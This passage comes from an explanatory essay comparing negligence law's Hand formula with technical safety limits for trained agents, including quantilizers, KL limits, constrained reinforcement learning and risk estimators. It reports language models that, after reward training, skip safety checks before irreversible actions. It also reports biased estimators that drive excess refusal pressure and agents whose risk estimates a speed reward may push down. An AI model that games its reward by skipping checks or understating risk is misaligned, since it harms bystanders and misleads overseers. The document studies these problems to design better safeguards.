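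One respondent also warned the British government that people might drive more aggressively around a car they thought too cautious. Sudden stops could lead to more rear-end crashes as well. But in the IIHS figures, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

A very strict standard also does harm if it keeps safer cars off the road. At the rates Teoh and colleagues found, each million miles driven by people instead of Waymo adds about 2.8 reportable crashes. This supports the British government's worry about delay, but only if the cars a stricter standard would exclude are as safe as Waymo's.

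### Inferring danger from caution

To drop useless precautions and keep useful ones, a developer needs to know why the demonstrators took them. How much effort people put into being careful is a clue. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) uses this effort to distinguish disasters from nuisances.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, but many rewards usually fit. If an expert walks around a puddle and around a cliff edge, the routes alone may not show which is worse, but people also slow down and watch their feet near a cliff.

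Hanslope and Aitchison built a small grid with a cliff along one side. On each move, the player chose a direction and a level of carefulness, c. The move went as intended with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and each extra level cost the same amount, k. Ignoring later moves, let D be the expected harm if a move goes wrong. Raising carefulness from c to c + 1 halves the chance of a mistake, so it is worth the cost when

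D / 2ᶜ⁺¹ > k.

This is the marginal Hand formula, and an observer can use it in reverse to infer the expected harm, D, from the level a player chooses. If a player stops at level c, the last increase was worthwhile and the next was not, so D lies between 2ᶜ × k and 2ᶜ⁺¹ × k. With k at one cent, choosing level 3 implies an expected harm of 8 to 16 cents, and choosing level 10 implies about $10 to $20.

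A standard method that did not account for carefulness located the cliff from 10,000 computer-generated games, but greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall. The new method, which did account for carefulness, captured the severity from 100 games by a computer expert. It also did so from ten games by a human, one of the researchers, although those estimates varied considerably. Players stated their carefulness directly by holding down a key. Inferring it from something like a truck's speed remains to be done.

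People also differ in how they treat risk. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) notes that most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume people care only about average outcomes. In a driving game with ten participants, a model that allowed for extra concern about bad outcomes described their behaviour more accurately, especially where they could crash. An observer who ignores this concern might mistake a nervous driver for one who knows about a serious danger.

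Both methods recover what the demonstrators believed or feared, which can be wrong. If drivers roll through stop signs, the method would infer that there is little danger there. At the blind corner, the experts give up four cents to slow down, which suggests that they expect at least four cents of harm from going fast. The developer therefore has good reason to ask them why they slow down before letting the truck speed up. If they are slowing for a gate that has been locked for years, the developer can let the truck keep its speed as long as the gate stays locked.

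## Can the legal test and the technical limits be compared on one scale?

The Hand formula weighs costs in dollars, while the technical limits are measured in density ratios, nats or counts of recorded actions. One way to compare them is to ask how often each would allow the same truck to take the same corner fast, and what that driving would cost everyone. No published work appears to compare negligence law with these limits in this way, and nobody has tested the comparison on a real system.

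### What each standard permits

Suppose again that experts go fast once in 1,000 passages. The proxy reward counts only time, so a trained truck goes fast as often as its limit allows. The table includes SPIBB, the offline method that changes how often an action is taken only if that action is well recorded, and constrained reinforcement learning, which caps a separate measure of harm.

| Standard | What it measures | What someone must know | Fast passages it permits |
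|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Cost of slowing against expected harm | Cost of slowing, chance and size of the harm | All if a fast passage does less than 4 cents of harm, otherwise none |
| Custom | Ordinary practice in the trade | What other drivers do, and why | No fixed number |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | How much likelier each action becomes | The experts' probabilities | 1 in 100 |
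| Chi-squared of at most 9 | Average density ratio, minus 1 | The experts' probabilities | About 10 in 100 |
| KL of at most 2.3 nats | Average logarithm of the density ratio | The experts' probabilities | About 43 in 100 |
| SPIBB | Number of recorded examples | Counts of each action | The recorded rate below the threshold, any rate above it |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Average harm | A way to measure the harm | The harm budget divided by the harm of one fast passage |

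The permitted rates can be converted into dollars. At a corner where the chance of a $1,000,000 collision is 1 in 10 million, each fast passage saves 4 cents and does 10 cents of expected harm, a net loss of 6 cents. At a safer corner, where the chance is 1 in 50 million, the expected harm falls to 2 cents, so each fast passage has a net gain of 2 cents. The next table gives the net result per 1,000 passages, compared with a truck that always slows.

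| Limit | Fast passages | Dangerous corner | Safer corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the experts | 1 | −$0.06 | +$0.02 |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 10 | −$0.60 | +$0.20 |
| Chi-squared of at most 9 | 96 | −$5.75 | +$1.92 |
| KL of at most 2.3 nats | 432 | −$25.90 | +$8.60 |
| No limit | 1,000 | −$60.00 | +$20.00 |
| Hand formula | 0 or 1,000 | $0.00 | +$20.00 |

The distance limits permit the same driving at both corners. A tight limit results in little loss at the dangerous corner but also little gain at the safer one, while a loose limit increases both.

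The Hand formula has the best result in both columns, but only because the table assumes that someone knows the risk. A developer who can't tell the corners apart can still apply the formula to an average. If a corner has a 1 in 4 chance of being the dangerous kind, the expected harm of a fast passage is exactly 4 cents. The truck should slow at every corner if the chance is higher than that, and may take every corner fast if it is lower. So if a developer can estimate the harm soundly, a distance limit adds nothing on average and is useful only for harms that the estimate leaves out.

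### Choosing q by the marginal test

The fraction q in a quantilizer works like an adjustable precaution. Raising q keeps the policy closer to the experts, which reduces reward but also lowers the maximum harm the policy can do. Under the marginal form of the Hand formula, a designer should keep raising q until the next small increase would reduce reward by as much as it reduces harm.

Suppose the proxy reward of the experts' actions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the experts cause an average unpriced harm of k, measured in the same units. The top fraction q of their actions then earns 1 − q/2 on average. The quantilizer's harm is at most k/q. If the reward omits harms but no benefits, the guarantee that Carey restates from Taylor's work becomes

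guaranteed value = 1 − q/2 − k/q.

A small increase in q gives up half a unit of reward per unit of q, and lowers the harm bound by k/q² per unit. These are equal when

q = √(2k).

With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for copying the experts. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 loses 0.05 of reward but removes 0.1 of possible harm. Raising it further to 0.3 loses another 0.05 of reward and removes only 0.033 of possible harm, so 0.2 is the better choice. If k is 0.5 or more, the formula gives a q of at least 1, and the policy should copy the experts.

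The calculation requires an estimate of k, which a company may be able to make even for harms that nobody has identified. It may know what its expert drivers cost it each year in injuries, repairs and claims without knowing which habits caused those losses. That total, minus any harm the reward already counts, is a rough estimate of k. The estimate will be too low if the worst accidents are too rare to have happened yet, or if the losses fall on people who never claim.

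Underestimating k leaves the guarantee further below its best possible value than overestimating k by the same factor does. A designer who sets q to 0.2 because k seems to be 0.02 gets a guarantee of 0.5 if k is really 0.08, when the best q would have given 0.6. If k is really 0.005, the guarantee is 0.875, when the best q would have given 0.9.

The truck's reward is not spread evenly, since only one rare act earns anything extra. At a given q the truck goes fast on 0.001/q of its passages and saves 4 cents each time. Compared with always slowing, its guaranteed gain per passage is

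($0.00004 − k) / q.

The truck should go fast every time if k is below $0.00004, because lowering q then always helps, and should copy the experts if k is above that. All the experts' harm comes from their one fast passage in 1,000, so k is below $0.00004 when a fast passage does less than 4 cents of harm. With a single risky act, choosing q this way therefore gives almost the same answer as the Hand formula. The only difference is that a truck at the dangerous corner copies the experts' rare lapses, which the Hand formula would forbid.

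### Worst case or expected harm?

The two methods differ more when there are many actions. The bound k/q assumes that all the experts' unpriced harm comes from the actions with the highest proxy reward. The Hand formula uses expected harm, so it weights that possibility by its probability.

Suppose k is 0.02 again, and a designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the harm is concentrated in the very highest-scoring actions and a 90% chance that it is spread evenly over all actions, in which case selecting by reward doesn't change it. The expected harm is then 0.1 × k/q + 0.9 × k, and the best q falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. The expected value rises to 0.92. But if the harm is concentrated, the policy achieves only 0.65, compared with the 0.8 that q = 0.2 would have guaranteed.

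A court asks what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so it would not require protection against every conceivable way harm could be distributed across actions. The likelihood of the worst case, where harm is concentrated in the actions that score highest, depends on the reward. A reward for saving time tends to favour actions that skip precautions, so a developer who uses one should expect much of the harm it leaves out to come from high-scoring actions. The worst-case calculation is then close to the expected one. For a reward that has little to do with safety, such as one for stacking boxes tidily, a standard based on the worst case would be needlessly strict.

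### Limits that also restrict caution

Courts rarely find anyone negligent for taking extra care, but distance limits restrict extra care as much as carelessness. Suppose the experts sound the horn on only 1 passage in 100, and a safety manager adds a reward for sounding it. A density-ratio limit of 10 lets the truck sound its horn on at most 10 passages in 100. The chi-squared limit allows about 31, and the KL limit about 64. Under any of these limits, the truck would break OSHA's rule on some passages.

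Designers can make a distance limit one-sided if they can say which of two actions is safer. The truck could then move probability towards slower speeds without restriction, and the ceiling of 1/q would apply only to faster ones. The harm bound would still hold, because moving probability to an action that is no more harmful cannot raise the total harm.

It is hard to know which action is safer. Stopping suddenly at the corner can be dangerous if another truck is close behind, even though it looks careful. If designers wrongly classify sudden stops as safe, they remove the limit from a dangerous action. With the symmetrical limit, designers do not have to judge which action is safer.

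### Does rarity reveal the size of a harm?

Another objection is that distance limits ignore how bad a harm is. If the experts brush against a cardboard box as rarely as they speed round a blind corner, a density-ratio limit allows the same increase in both. The Hand formula would allow far more scraped boxes than collisions.

The objection has less force if the experts took more care where the stakes were higher. In Hanslope and Aitchison's model of careful players, each extra level of care costs the same and halves the chance of a mistake. If each level costs 1 cent, a player makes a $10 mistake about once in 500 moves and a $10,000 mistake about once in 500,000. The remaining expected harm is about 2 cents a move in both cases.

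A density-ratio limit of 10 lets the expected harm rise to at most 20 cents a move for either kind of mistake. The limit reflects severity through the experts' own behaviour, because they make the more harmful mistake less often. A KL limit largely discards that information. At 2.3 nats, the $10 mistake could happen on 48% of moves, for an expected harm of $4.80 a move, and the $10,000 mistake could happen on 21%, for about $2,100.

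This argument works only if the experts judged the dangers well. Drivers who have never seen a collision may be no more careful at the blind corner than beside the boxes, and then their recordings won't show that the corner is more dangerous.

### Capping the harm itself

Constrained reinforcement learning is the technical method closest to negligence law. It gives the agent a separate harm cost alongside its reward, and asks for the policy that maximises

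average reward, subject to average harm cost ≤ d,

where d is the harm budget. A common way to solve this is to maximise

average reward − λ × (average harm cost − d).

The training program raises the multiplier λ while harm is over budget and lowers it while harm is under budget, but never below zero. A policy that does no harm therefore incurs no penalty for being more careful than the experts, however far it has moved from them.

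When reward and harm are both measured in dollars, λ is the reward gained from the last permitted dollar of harm, so it can be compared with the Hand formula. The formula requires at least one dollar of benefit for each dollar of harm, which corresponds to λ = 1. Suppose the harm budget is a tenth of a cent per passage. At the dangerous corner, the truck may go fast on 1 passage in 100, and λ settles at 0.4. The last permitted dollar of harm saves only 40 cents of time, so the budget is too loose. At the safer corner, the truck may go fast on 5 passages in 100, and λ settles at 2, so the budget is too tight.

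If one harm budget covers both corners and the truck passes through them equally often, the best policy always slows at the dangerous corner and goes fast on 10% of passes through the safer one. A harm budget therefore puts risk where it saves the most time, which a distance limit cannot do.

### Averages and bad days

The budget applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still have some very harmful episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that does no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 units of harm in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, within a budget of 25, but the harm in each of those ten episodes is four times the budget.

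Five standard methods were tested on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, average costs were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most policies also exceeded the limit on average across all episodes. On the easiest task, the three methods with the best returns had average costs of 47 to 52. The only method with an average cost within the limit, at 19, earned a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for those three. Its worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 139.

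Stricter constraints did not solve this. On the easiest task, 16 constrained settings from four families of methods all failed to bring the worst tenth of episodes within budget, and return fell towards zero as the penalties grew. But on simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the outcome depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive. Expert truck drivers show that this is possible at the blind corner by slowing down and still making their deliveries.

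Li, Ruan and Geng (2025), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cap a quantile of harm instead, for example by requiring that 95% of episodes stay within budget. This works for frequent harms such as bumping into obstacles, but it would not restrain the truck. A truck that always took the dangerous corner fast would collide in about 0.2% of years, so its cost would be zero in well over 95% of them. An average over the worst tenth of years would include those collisions and come to $20,000 a year.

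Li and colleagues also found that a one-sided penalty can still produce too much caution during training. Early policies may do several times the permitted harm, which drives λ up quickly. Once the policy is safe, λ falls slowly, because even a harmless policy is only d under budget. Their method corrects this by letting λ fall up to about nine times faster than it rises.

### When a larger penalty changes little

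In principle, an agent that maximises average reward already applies the Hand formula to any harm its reward includes, with the penalty for that harm as the loss L. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail in practice. They trained language models on office and customer-service tasks in which a hidden hazard was present about one time in ten. A model could act at once or give up a little reward to check first.

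The table gives the share of hazardous episodes in which each of two models caused harm. GRPO is a widely used training method that compares several attempts at the same task, and the Lagrangian version adds a multiplier for harm. TAP is Dong and colleagues' method.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 31.2% | 84.8% | 34.4% |
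| GRPO | 99.7% | 86.3% | 99.3% | 86.1% |
| Lagrangian GRPO | 99.1% | 91.4% | 97.2% | 71.5% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 27.9% |

After ordinary training, the models stopped making most of the checks they had made before. This was reasonable under the reward function, because episodes without a check scored higher on average even after the penalties. A lawyer applying the Hand formula would say that the penalty for an irreversible loss was too low.

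Raising the penalty barely helped. When Dong and colleagues multiplied it by 4 and by 8, most hazardous episodes still ended in harm. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts to a standard spread. If one attempt in a group of eight fails badly and the other seven score about the same, the failure gets a rescaled score of about −2.6 whether the penalty was a thousand dollars or a million, so the size of the loss L has almost no effect. Groups in which nothing went wrong still push the policy towards skipping the check.

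TAP gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It aims at the certainty equivalent, the sure reward that a risk-averse person would accept in place of the gamble:

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × reward)),

where β is negative, and a larger negative value means more aversion to risk. Applied directly to the truck's dollars, with β set so that β times the $1,000,000 loss has size 2, this formula treats the 2-cent risk at the safer corner as if it cost 6.4 cents. The truck would then have to slow there too.

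This resembles giving bodily injury extra weight in the Hand formula, but Dong and colleagues justify it by the preferences of the agent's user. That justification works when the user is the one who might lose files, but not at the blind corner, where the user is a warehouse company and someone else is at risk. A company with little aversion to risk could choose a β close to zero, but under negligence law its preference would not justify endangering a cleaner.

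### Who estimates the risk?

The Hand formula and harm budgets both depend on an estimate of harm, and a small error can reverse the answer. At the dangerous corner, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.5 makes the expected harm equal to the 4 cents saved. A distance limit depends on the model of the experts instead, so it is affected by errors in that model rather than in the estimate of harm.

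Some agents already make this estimate. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller for agents that use software tools. Before each action, the controller multiplies the estimated probability of a mistake by the estimated consequence, then decides whether to proceed, verify, try the action in isolation, ask a question, seek approval or abstain. It relies on estimates because no one can observe the true values.

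*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses for the Hand formula, and that courts could use these assessments as evidence. They would be useful evidence of what a developer could have known. But if the agent were trained only on speed, its estimates would partly reflect that proxy reward. Such training does not reward accurate collision estimates, and it may push them down if high estimates make the truck slow.

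*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) measured how a biased estimate affects constrained training. Han trained a model to answer questions about images, with separate 10% limits on how often it could help with harmful requests and how often it could refuse harmless ones. Another model estimated both rates.

If the estimate is too high by b, training pushes the true rate toward the budget minus b. Han's estimator overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so a 10% budget became an impossible target of −6%. The multiplier on refusals kept rising, although an independent judge found that the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. An estimate that is too low can disable the limit entirely.

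Han corrected the estimates with about 200 labelled answers for each question. Harmful answers then fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% under the uncorrected budgets and 8.9% under standard training. The correction worked because harmful answers were common enough to appear in the labelled samples. If a collision happens once in 10 million fast passages, 200 labelled passages would almost certainly include no collisions.

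Engineers can also use both kinds of limit at once. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, caps a measured safety cost and adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy. The cap covers harms that designers can measure, and the KL penalty gives some protection against the rest, though this protection is weaker for rare acts.

### Developers who cannot predict the court

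Even a developer with good estimates may not know what a court will require. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined how this uncertainty changes the care people take. Their earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the model. Let x be the risk a company creates, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the expected loss to others and F(x) the chance that a court finds x too high. If the company pays the whole loss whenever it is liable, its expected profit is

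B(x) − F(x) × L(x).

At the best level for society, a little more risk adds as much to the company's benefit as to other people's losses. The effect of that extra risk on the company's profit is then

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L,

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the loss and the chance of liability rise with x. If the result is positive, the company takes too little care, because it may escape liability. If it is negative, the company takes too much, because extra care makes it less likely to pay for the whole loss.

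Suppose a company at the best level of care causes $1,000 of expected harm a year and has an even chance of being held liable. Cutting the risk by 1% would cost it $10 and save other people $10. The company's expected payments would fall by only $5, because it has an even chance of not being held liable. If the cut also lowers the chance of liability by 1 percentage point, the company saves another $10. It then gains $15 by spending $10, so it becomes more careful than it should be. If the chance falls by only 0.2 points, the total gain is $7, and the company wouldn't make the cut even if it had been causing slightly too much harm.

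These distortions occur even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell found that too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero. The dangerous corner is such a case, since the truck should always slow there. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives a similar example, in which a $900 precaution is worth taking because it removes a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury. But a company that cares only about its own costs won't take it unless it expects to be held liable more than 90% of the time.

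The model assumes that companies care only about expected profit. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion pushes companies towards more care, and a developer that fears one enormous verdict may well behave that way.

Developers may also expect courts to follow custom more closely than the Hand formula suggests. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tested how language models judge negligence. Like people, the models condemned a missing precaution much more harshly when told that 90% of people took it than when told that 10% did, and the precaution's cost barely mattered. If jurors reason this way, the experts' rate of slowing predicts a verdict better than the four cents saved, and staying close to the experts helps protect developers from liability.

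A regulator could remove the uncertainty by announcing a numerical limit in advance. In Calfee and Craswell's model, companies comply exactly with a known standard if it is set at the best level. But no single ceiling on the density ratio could be best for both corners, because the truck should always slow at one and never needs to slow at the other.
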